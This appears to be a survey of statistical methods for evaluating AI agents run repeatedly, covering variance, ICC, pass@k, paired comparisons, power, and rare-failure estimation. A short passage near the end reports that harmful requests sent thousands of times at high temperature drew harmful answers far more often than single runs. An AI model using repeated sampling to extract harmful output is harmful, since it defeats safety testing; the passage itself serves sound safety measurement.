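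Repetition is also the only way to make the score on a fixed set of tasks more precise, but the runs don't have to be spread evenly. A task that the agent always passes adds no run-to-run variance, so extra runs on it don't make the average more precise. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends *Neyman allocation*, which gives each task a number of runs proportional to its standard deviation, √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). If the agent had a 50% chance of passing half the tasks and its results on the other half never varied, using every run on the first half would halve the variance of the score compared with an even split.

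The standard deviations are unknown at the start, so the evaluator has to estimate them from a few pilot runs on every task. The method is therefore unsuitable for finding uncommon failures. A task that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five pilot runs, and the procedure would then give it no further runs. The pilot can also bias the score, much as early stopping does, if its results determine how many more runs each task gets. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) avoids this by fixing the weight of the pilot runs in advance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) instead uses disagreement between repeated runs to bound the error of the score, which allows a narrower confidence interval when the runs mostly agree.

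### Why pooling all the runs overstates precision

Ten runs at each of 500 tasks produce 5,000 results, with a standard error of 1.6 points for the wider population of tasks. The formula √(μ(1 − μ)/5,000) gives only 0.7 points because it treats all 5,000 results as independent, when results from the same task are correlated.

Milletarì and Kundu show the effect in a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, where they drew the success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1. Pooling the 400 results gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. Adding runs kept shrinking the pooled standard error, although the simulation still had only 20 tasks.

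Mustahsan and colleagues mistakenly give the pooled formula in their recommendations, but the intervals in their results don't match it. On the easiest level of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, they ran GPT-4o 64 times on each of 53 questions and report 22.7% accuracy, plus or minus 8.7 points. The pooled formula would have given plus or minus 1.4 points.

A simple remedy is to average the T runs at each task and then compute the standard error from the n averages:

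SE = s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the task averages. This covers both sources of variance, since the averages differ partly because the tasks do and partly because of chance in the runs.

Tasks can also be related to one another. A reading test may ask several questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors* for such tests. The squared clustered error is the usual squared standard error plus an extra term. To get this term, one multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every pair of questions in the same group, adds up the products, doubles the sum and divides by n². If the model tends to get questions in a group right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered error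 for an Anthropic model was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC) is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two runs of the same randomly chosen task. It is 0 if every task has the same success probability, and 1 if the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the rest. In the 500-task example it is 0.124/0.224, or about 0.55.

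Pooling results understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (T − 1) × ICC. With ten runs per task and an ICC of 0.55, the factor is about 6, so the true standard error is about 2.4 times the pooled one.

Estimating the ICC takes at least two runs per task. The average of the tasks' sample variances, each computed with a divisor of T − 1, estimates σ². The variance of the task averages overestimates τ² because chance spreads the averages out even when the tasks are equally hard. To correct for this, the evaluator has to subtract σ²/T. Mustahsan and colleagues' formula omits this correction. For GPT-5 on the easiest level of GAIA, their ICC was 0.797 with two runs per task and 0.774 with 64, and the omission is enough to explain the whole drop.

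Mustahsan and colleagues follow a convention from medical research that labels an ICC above 0.75 "good reliability" and one below 0.50 "poor reliability". Those labels can mislead someone choosing an agent. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0, while one that always fails half its tasks and always passes the other half has an ICC of 1. The ICC depends on the mix of tasks as well as the agent, so reports should include the success rate with it.

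### pass@k and pass^k

Two other measures describe repeated attempts more directly. For a task with success probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed is pᵏ. Averaging these probabilities over the tasks gives *pass@k* and *pass^k*, respectively.

As Milletarì and Kundu recount, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard estimator of pass@k in 2021, in a paper on models that write code. The measure suits coding because automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with a user. A customer usually can't choose the best of five conversations, so it matters whether the agent succeeds every time.

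If a task has c successes in T runs, the unbiased estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(T − c, k)/C(T, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(T, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. The second formula, for example, is the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. Both require k to be no larger than T. They also require that one run doesn't affect the next, so *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) limits them to trials that start from a reset environment.

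Two agents with the same 80% average show how much these measures can differ. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the others.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 80% |
| pass^8 | 17% | 80% |
| ICC | 0 | 1 |

Agent A is better if a checker can recognize a good result among eight attempts, while Agent B is better if all eight must succeed. Agent A's pass^8 is its average success rate raised to the eighth power, 0.8⁸ = 17%. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that pass^k can't be lower than the average raised to the power k. A much higher measured value therefore indicates that success probabilities vary from task to task, or that something else the runs share, such as a server's condition, affects their outcomes.

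Estimates of pass^k are very noisy when k is close to T. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. The estimator is right on average, but with ten runs and k = 8 it can only give 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so any single estimate may be far off.

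A simpler estimator, (c/T)ᵏ, varies less but is too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 80%, run ten times, it estimates pass^8 at 29% on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, reports this version because the unbiased one is zero whenever a task has fewer than k successes. That is a reasonable concern for a single task, but averaging over 507 tasks largely cancels the noise in the unbiased estimator and doesn't remove the bias in the simpler one.

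Reporting several of these measures can show what has improved. Milletarì and Kundu tested Qwen-3.8-27b on the same business tasks before and after additional training. The training raised pass@1 in all five business areas, but the difference in pass@5 was not statistically significant and pass@20 was nearly unchanged. Estimates of pass^k also rose. The model had mostly become more dependable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, rather than learning to solve new ones.

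### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

The score of one system includes luck in the choice of tasks. When two systems attempt the same tasks, they share much of that luck, because a hard task tends to be hard for both. A *paired comparison* takes the difference between the systems on each task and then averages the differences. The variance of the difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

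The covariance is positive when the systems tend to succeed on the same tasks. An unpaired comparison then overstates the uncertainty because it omits the covariance.

Suppose system A passes 170 of 500 tasks and system B passes 150, with one run each. Treating these as independent samples gives a difference of 4 points, with a 95% interval of −1.8 to 9.8. But both systems ran the same tasks. Both passed 110 of them, A alone passed another 60, and B alone passed another 40. Pairing the results by task narrows the interval to 0.1 to 7.9 points, which just excludes zero, without any more runs.

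Pairing also makes repetitions more useful relative to additional tasks. For a single system, most of the variance often comes from differences between tasks, which repetition can't reduce. A paired comparison cancels the difficulty the two systems share, so the remaining variance comes mostly from chance differences between runs. Wang measured both sources of variance across many benchmarks and model pairs and found that run-to-run variance was typically larger when the models were similar, though a low temperature reversed this on one coding benchmark.

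Pairing and averaging let an evaluator detect smaller differences between models. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem needs a gap of about 11 points to reach statistical significance for typical pairs of models near 50% accuracy. Pairing alone reduces that to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

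An average improvement can hide losses on particular tasks. In the banking tasks that Milletarì and Kundu studied, the additional training raised the average success rate from 47.9% to 62.4%, but the observed rate fell on 28 of the 104 tasks. Some of those falls will be due to chance, since each task's rate came from a limited number of runs.

### Statistical power

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. *Statistical power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a stated size. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power with a two-sided 5% significance level. At that significance level, the test would wrongly report a difference between two identical systems 5% of the time.

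To be significant at that level, an observed difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed differences vary around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference Δ therefore has to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For two systems with failure rates p₁ and p₂ and N independent runs each, solving for N gives

N = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/Δ²

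Distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate takes 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.01², or about 2,300 runs per system. On average, the better system would fail about 23 times and the worse one 46 times. With 500 runs each, the expected counts are 5 and 10, and the test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Runs per system |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
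| 1% and 5% | about 280 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% and 11% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 |

A doubling of the failure rate is much harder to detect when the rates are low, because both systems produce so few failures. If a long record has established that the old system fails 1% of the time, the new system needs just under 1,000 runs for the same power, since only the new system's rate is uncertain.

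These figures require independent runs, either all at one task or one each at tasks drawn separately for each system. For a paired comparison on n shared tasks, with T runs per task for each system, Miller gives the formula

n = 2.80² × (ω² + σ_A²/T + σ_B²/T)/Δ²

Here ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between the systems' success probabilities, and σ_A² and σ_B² are their within-task variances. In Miller's example, success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between the two systems is 0.5, and there is no within-task variance. This makes ω² 1/12, though the paper gives 1/9 by mistake. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes about 730 questions, not the 969 Miller reports.

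The formula also shows that when the number of tasks is fixed, repetition can reduce the smallest detectable difference only to a limit. With 198 questions, the same ω² and a within-task variance of 1/6 for each system, one run per question is enough to detect a difference of 12.9 points with 80% power. Ten runs per question reduce this to 6.8 points. Unlimited runs would reduce it only to 5.7, so an evaluator who wants to detect a smaller difference needs more questions.

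## Experiments that ran the same agents many times

The formulas in the previous section assume that the within-task and between-task variances are known. To measure them, researchers have to run the same agent on the same tasks repeatedly. Studies that do this use the word "run" for different things. Here a run is still one attempt at one task, and a *sweep* is one run of every task in a benchmark.

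### How far a benchmark score moves

Bjarnason and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, with 60,000 runs. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (the same model with further training for coding) and Devstral-2, which is about four times as large. Each model worked in two *scaffolds*, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which are programs that supply a model with tools. Each combination ran at the model developer's recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Each of the 12 resulting configurations made ten passes through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by automatic tests.

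The table gives the average score over ten sweeps and the standard deviation from sweep to sweep, both in percentage points.

| Model and scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
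| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That range would widen with more sweeps, since the extremes of ten draws from a normal distribution are about 3 standard deviations apart on average and those of a hundred draws about 5. The standard deviation does not tend to grow with the number of sweeps, and its median across configurations was 1.5 points. At that level, two single sweeps of an unchanged agent would differ by at least 2 points about a third of the time. Developers often announce improvements of 2 or 3 points based on a single sweep of each version.

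Temperature 0 did not reduce the variation in any of the six pairs. The standard deviation was higher in four of them, but ten sweeps give only a rough estimate of it (the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value), so the increases may be due to chance. The effect on the average score is clearer. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points on nano-agent and 15 on R2E-Gym, while Devstral-2 hardly changed.

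Some differences are much larger than all this noise. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other, a gap that a single sweep of each would have shown.

### Where the runs part

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared runs of the same task token by token to find where they first differed. This was always within the first 1% of the run. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the corresponding medians were the 9th and 32nd tokens.

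They argue that an early difference spreads through the rest of the run, so runs of longer tasks should vary more. The Django runs described earlier show how this can happen. The experiment doesn't establish how often it does, since two runs can differ in wording at the 5th token and still make the same repair. Temperature 0 delayed the first difference roughly tenfold for DeepSWE-preview, but the standard deviation of its score stayed at 1.0. Qwen3-32B's runs also diverged later, yet its scores varied slightly more. When runs first differ therefore seems to be a poor guide to how much their results will vary.

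Because results vary between runs, retrying a task can help if there is a way to recognize a correct repair. DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run but 52.9% in at least one of five runs. The largest such gain, 24.9 points, came from Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature 0.

### Nine sweeps or thirty-six

Bjarnason and colleagues used these standard deviations to calculate how many sweeps each agent needs for 80% power to detect a difference between two agents, at the usual 5% significance level. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference takes 2 × 2.80² × 1.5²/2², or 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Detecting a 1-point difference would take 8 sweeps per agent for the least variable configuration and 51 for the most variable.

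Nine sweeps of 500 tasks take 4,500 runs per agent, and 36 sweeps take 18,000. The total number of runs matters more than the number of sweeps, because the standard deviation of a sweep's score depends on how many tasks are in it. On a benchmark of 125 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be 3 points instead of 1.5, so detecting a 2-point difference would take 36 sweeps, which is again 4,500 runs.

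The table also lists one or two sweeps for large differences. These entries are correct only if the evaluator knows the standard deviation from elsewhere, since one sweep is not enough to estimate it.

A larger omission is variation between tasks, since the calculation covers only variation between sweeps of the same 500. The result can be used to judge whether agent A beats agent B on SWE-bench Verified, but not whether A is better at repairing software in general, because B might do better on another 500 repairs. Suppose the gap between the two agents' success probabilities varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Even unlimited sweeps of 500 tasks could then reliably detect only differences of 2.5 points or more in the wider population of repairs, so the 36 sweeps that detect a 1-point difference on the benchmark would not establish a 1-point difference in that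 population.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks, split into two sessions of 512 runs. In the first session 103 runs succeeded, and in the second 97. The agent never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so all the variation between runs came from the other 35. The standard deviation of a session's score was 1.0 percentage point. The binomial formula overstates this as 1.75 points because it treats all 512 runs as equally likely to succeed, and so counts stable differences between tasks as chance. Those differences do add uncertainty if the 128 tasks are meant to represent a wider population. In that case the same data imply a standard error of about 3 points, which the binomial formula understates.

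### Equal totals, different tasks

An agent's total score can stay steady across runs while its results on individual tasks change. Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, tested agents that operate websites, running every configuration three times. On 187 online shopping tasks, a plain agent using GPT-5.4-mini solved an average of 38.5%, with a standard deviation between runs of only 0.9 percentage points, or fewer than two tasks. Yet it solved 87 tasks at least once and only 52 all three times, so 35 tasks, nearly a fifth of the set, had mixed results.

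The total stays steady because gains and losses largely cancel. If 35 tasks like these change independently, the total typically moves by only three or four tasks. The agent therefore looks consistent from its three scores, even though a shopper who gave it one of those 35 tasks could see it succeed once and fail the next time. Gemini 3 Flash varied less, with mixed results on 22 of the 187 tasks.

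Hajimiri and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents benefit from modules that store skills or memories from earlier tasks. When the agents had the same number of steps, a plain agent could beat an agent with one of the modules in one sweep and lose to it in the next, so two researchers who each ran one sweep could have published opposite conclusions. Averaged over three sweeps, and with extra steps to use the tokens that the modules would have used, the plain agent had the highest overall success rate on the WebArena benchmark with all three models.

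Memory also changes what counts as a repetition. If an agent keeps no memory between tasks, a tester can run the tasks in any order and repeat any one of them alone. An agent that learns carries the results of one task into the next, so a chance failure early in the sequence may affect every later task. To measure such an agent's variation, the tester has to repeat the whole sequence, starting each time with an empty memory.

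### Do rankings survive a repeat?

People who use benchmarks to choose between models care more about the ranking than the scores. In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 105 mathematics problems to answer without tools, in English and Spanish and with two styles of prompt. Each model ran through each version three times at a temperature of 0.7. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the ranking from a single run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking by majority result over all three runs. Using two runs removed about 83% of these reversals, and the researchers recommend at least two.

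This finding is less alarming than it sounds, because eight models form 28 pairs and one reversal among them is enough to count a ranking as unstable. Some of the models were also nearly tied, with Grok-4 scoring 79.7% overall and o3-mini 77.5%, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Using three sweeps instead of one did not change which pairs of models differed significantly. The reversals therefore seem to have been among models that the test could not separate. The three-sweep ranking is also an imperfect reference, since it includes the single sweeps that are compared with it and would itself change if the experiment were repeated.

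Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues found that running three sweeps instead of one reduced the standard error by only about 5%. If all the error had come from random variation between sweeps, the reduction would have been 42%. With only 105 problems, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of problems, and more sweeps of the same problems cannot reduce that uncertainty.

Rankings can be much steadier when each score averages many judgments. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) repeated the judging ten times on leaderboards where one language model judges the answers of others. Many individual verdicts changed, but when scores were averaged over roughly 500 to 800 prompts, no candidate went from beating the reference model to losing to it, and the top model stayed the same with all four judges. Two candidates in the middle of one table swapped places in 4 of the 10 repeats. The repeats measured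 only the judges' randomness, so rankings could change more if the candidates' answers were also regenerated.

Changing the prompts is a harder test than repeating them. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight models by how reproducibly they analyzed the structure of a prompt, then resampled the prompts to see which ranks held. The worst model kept its rank in 99% of the resamples and the second worst in 86%. The top two each kept theirs in 68%, and the middle four in only 27% to 48%. The ranking was therefore much better evidence of which model to avoid than of which to choose. Nobody can now repeat the study as designed, because providers withdrew four of the eight models within ten weeks.

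### Sixty-four runs per question

Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of GAIA's 165 questions. They also ran eight configurations 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They wanted to know how many runs it takes to measure the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from differences between tasks.

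The ICC fell as they added runs, then levelled off by 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels of GAIA and by about 32 on the hardest. They therefore recommend 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and at least 32 for complex reasoning.

The fall is largely an artifact of the bias described in the previous section. Their estimate of the between-task variance still includes some within-task variance, and more of it when there are few runs. The published ICCs are enough to correct this. If the ICC is r, the between-task estimate is r/(1 − r) times the within-task variance, and subtracting 1/T from that ratio, where T is the number of runs, removes the excess.

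| GAIA level and model | Published, 2 runs | Published, 64 runs | Corrected, 2 runs | Corrected, 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, GPT-4o | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.573 | 0.558 |
| Level 2, GPT-4o | 0.706 | 0.662 | 0.655 | 0.660 |
| Level 3, GPT-4o | 0.428 | 0.304 | 0.199 | 0.296 |
| Level 1, GPT-5 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Level 2, GPT-5 | 0.774 | 0.745 | 0.745 | 0.744 |
| Level 3, GPT-5 | 0.686 | 0.629 | 0.628 | 0.627 |

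In five of the six rows, the corrected figure for two runs is within 0.015 of the corrected figure for 64. The exception is GPT-4o on the hardest level, where its accuracy on the 26 questions was only 6.6%. Two runs of each question would produce three or four successes in total, which is too few for a good estimate. The recommended 8, 16 and 32 runs are therefore mostly the numbers needed to make the formula's error small, and an evaluator who applied the standard correction could use far fewer.

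An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise, and precision depends heavily on the number of tasks. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) reports five repeat runs of one agent configuration, Astra Max, on each of 29 tasks. The ICC was 0.655, with a 95% interval from 0.389 to 0.846. That interval includes values from all three of the grades ("poor", "moderate" and "good") that Mustahsan and colleagues use. Tasks in this benchmark can ask an agent to order items by a measured property. For one group of items worth a quarter of the task's score, two runs gave the correct order, two gave the exact reverse, and the fifth swapped one pair.

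Mustahsan and colleagues also propose trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises with it, but their own results show why this is a poor rule. On the hardest level of GAIA, GPT-5 scored 44.2% and GPT-4o scored 6.6%. GPT-5's ICC was twice as high, which they read as an improvement in consistency. But the published figures imply that its within-task variance was also twice as high, at about 0.09 compared with 0.04 for GPT-4o, which was steady because it nearly always failed. On FRAMES, with search, GPT-5 scored 77.3% and GPT-4o scored 63.5%, but GPT-5's ICC was lower, at 0.496 compared with 0.735. Under the proposed rule, this 14-point gain would not be trusted, although GPT-5's lower consistency is no evidence that the gain was luck. A paired comparison of the two models on the same questions would test directly whether it was.

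### Scoring consistency

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure reliability independently of accuracy. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the remaining 24 tasks in the original set because other researchers had found errors in them. Each model attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed that setting. The researchers measured robustness in separate runs.

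One of their twelve metrics, *outcome consistency*, scores whether an agent gets the same result each time. If p̂ is the share of successful runs at a task, the score for that task is

C = (2p̂ − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over tasks. It is 1 if all the runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

With few runs, the score is too high on average. Take an agent with a 50% chance of success, which should score 0. Five runs can never split evenly. They split 3–2 with a probability of 20/32, which scores 0.04; 4–1 with a probability of 10/32, which scores 0.36; and 5–0 with a probability of 2/32, which scores 1. The expected score is 0.025 + 0.1125 + 0.0625 = 0.2. For K runs and a true success probability p, the expected score is

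(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

so the excess shrinks as the runs increase and disappears if the agent always or never succeeds.

| Chance of success | True consistency | Expected score with 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

Replacing C with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias. Even uncorrected, the bias doesn't change the expected order of the 15 models. Because all of them had five runs per task, it raises low scores more than high ones and shrinks every expected gap by a fifth. But comparing the uncorrected scores with those from a study that used 50 runs would be misleading.

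Different versions of the metric also exist. The formula in Princeton HAL's *Methodology*, a page on the website that presents the results, divides the variance of each task's results by p̂(1 − p̂) instead of by the largest possible variance. Every task with mixed results then scores 0, whether the agent succeeds three times in five or four, and the overall score is the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In the acknowledgements of their conference paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome-consistency calculation of an earlier version. Anyone quoting a figure for this metric should check which formula produced it.

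### Did reliability improve more slowly than accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability scores rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Outcome consistency remained low, and agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The models' stated confidence moved closer to their average success rate, but on GAIA they did not get better at identifying which answers were wrong.

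The overall score is an average of consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the models' confidence. Its slow rise is partly a result of this averaging, because most models already scored close to the maximum for coping with injected faults and altered formats, and those components had little room to improve. The study also used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy. It equals 1 minus four times the within-task variance, so an agent that fails 90% of the time on every task scores the same as one that succeeds 90% of the time. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which Princeton HAL's *Key Findings* attributes to larger models having more possible routes to a solution, each of which may turn out differently. That may be true, but smaller models may also have scored well because they had more tasks they could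 never solve, which count as perfectly consistent. Comparing models only on tasks that both can sometimes solve would help separate the two explanations.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two imperfect models with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictably they fail. One objection to measuring this is that better models will make it unnecessary, because a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this for a perfect model but reply that current models are far from perfect and that developers keep producing harder benchmarks.

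How much outcome consistency adds to accuracy depends on how accurate the agent is. An agent with 80% accuracy can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so measuring it adds a lot. At 99% accuracy, the lowest possible value is 0.96, so measuring it adds almost nothing.

Some recent models are approaching that point on some tasks. *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning for data-science agents, ran three models ten times on each of 45 tasks. On the tasks with yes-or-no scoring, GPT-6 Astra's chances of succeeding at least once and of succeeding every time stayed close together as the number of attempts grew. For GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two chances were far apart by five attempts. These weaker models could nearly match Astra if someone picked their best attempt, but not if every attempt had to be right. Astra was also inconsistent on tasks that asked for a range of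 values, and its worst result got much worse as the number of attempts grew. The objection may therefore become valid for some kinds of task long before others.

### Longer tasks

Most of the tasks described so far would take a person minutes. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. These would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to over two hours. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, at a temperature of 0.7, producing 23,392 completed runs.

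With the standard scaffold, the average success rate was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The decline depended strongly on the kind of work. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, the software engineering score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the document processing score fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 minutes may need only a few tool calls, so human working time only roughly indicates how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

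Khanal and colleagues report that success rates fall faster than they would if errors compounded steadily. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, from which they predicted 0.758⁴ = 33% on long ones, but they observed 22%. This prediction assumes that a long task is equivalent to four short ones. By their own definitions, short tasks take up to 5 minutes and long ones 30 to 120, a ratio of at least six, which would lower the prediction to 19% or less. The slight recovery on the longest tasks is also evidence against an accelerating decline. Some failures may have occurred because each run was limited to 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens.

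They also report that long tasks "amplify" the variance of the strongest models, and treat this as a sign of ability. Their measure divides the variance of success rates across longer tasks by the variance across shorter ones, so it can't show how much repeated runs of one task differ. The average success rates also explain most of the result, because the variance of a pass/fail result with success rate p is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50%. DeepSeek V3's average fell from 93% to 83%, which is closer to 50% and alone predicts a ratio of 2.2. The measured ratio was 2.5. Llama 3.1 8B's average fell from 18% to 5%, which is further from 50% and predicts a ratio of 0.3, the same as the measured ratio.

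The ranking of the models changed with task length. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest score on short tasks, at 94.9%, but came fourth on very long ones, at 66.7%. Its lead on short tasks means little, because four models were within 2 points of one another, with intervals of 4 to 5 points on each side. The drop is meaningful, since the other three models scored near 80% on the very long tasks. Repeating only the short tasks would not have revealed it, however many trials were run.

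In a trial with 19 tasks, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after finishing the short tasks and before reaching the long ones. The missing runs inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Khanal and colleagues excluded the affected runs from the results and moved to paid access. Testers handle interrupted runs differently. Hajimiri and colleagues reran tasks after a browser crash or network fault, whereas Mustahsan and colleagues counted a timeout as a wrong answer. Each choice can be reasonable, but the failure rates are not comparable across them.

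### Why the recommended numbers differ

Recommendations range from two or three runs per task to 36, and some researchers recommend more. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes about 100 repetitions of each data-science prompt, to show the full spread of answers and how often the generated code works. The recommendations differ because the repetitions are meant to measure different things.

| Source | Runs per task | What they are for |
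|---|---|---|
| Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues | at least 2 | a steadier ranking of eight models |
| Khanal and colleagues | at least 3 | average success by model and task length |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 5 (used, not prescribed) | consistency averaged over a benchmark |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | 8–16, or at least 32 | a settled ICC, with an uncorrected formula |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 9 or 36 | detecting a gap of 2 points or 1 point on 500 tasks |
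| *One Run Is Not Enough* | about 100 | the spread of responses to one prompt |

The number of runs needed to detect a given difference between two agents depends on the size of the benchmark. With the median variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, detecting a 2-point difference takes 36 runs per task on a benchmark of 125 tasks, 9 on one of 500 tasks and 3 on one of 2,000. Recommendations of three runs and of 36 could therefore come from the same formula.

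The smaller numbers of runs are too few for someone who depends on one particular task. An agent that succeeds in all three runs of a task could still have a failure rate as high as 63%, based on the 95% upper limit that the rule of three approximates. Five successes in five runs lower the limit to 45%, and 36 in 36 lower it to 8%.

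## Estimating failures too rare to count

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further to write more secure code. One task was to write code that compares a secret token with the one a user supplies. The time an ordinary equality test takes can reveal information about the secret, so the model should use a function whose running time doesn't depend on the secret. The model typically makes no mistakes on this task in 2,000 runs, either before or after the extra training.

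By the rule of three, no failures in 2,000 runs puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. A service that ran the task a million times could therefore fail anywhere from zero to 1,500 times. The test also can't show whether the extra training helped, because both versions of the model pass it. Reichherzer and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training helped.

Several research groups have developed ways to estimate the rates of rare failures from far fewer runs than a direct count needs. Each method relies on assumptions that counting doesn't require.

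### Rare inputs and rare outputs

An overall failure rate of one in 100,000 can mean that one query in 100,000 makes the system fail every time, or that every query makes it fail once in 100,000 runs. A tester has to try more queries to find the first kind of failure and run the same query more times to find the second. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that safety tests have concentrated on the range of inputs and neglected the range of outputs that one input can produce.

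Researchers sent 313 harmful requests to five open models. At temperature 0, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 runs per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address variation between queries. Every query has some probability of producing the failure on a single run, even if it never did so in testing. The highest such probability among a million queries will usually be higher than the highest among a thousand. Jones and colleagues forecast it in five steps:

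1. For each of m test queries, measure the failure probability p.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries scored at least that high. The share is 1/m for the top query, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to those ten points.
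5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries in deployment. This gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability through p = exp(−exp(−ψ)). (The paper's formula has the wrong sign on b.)

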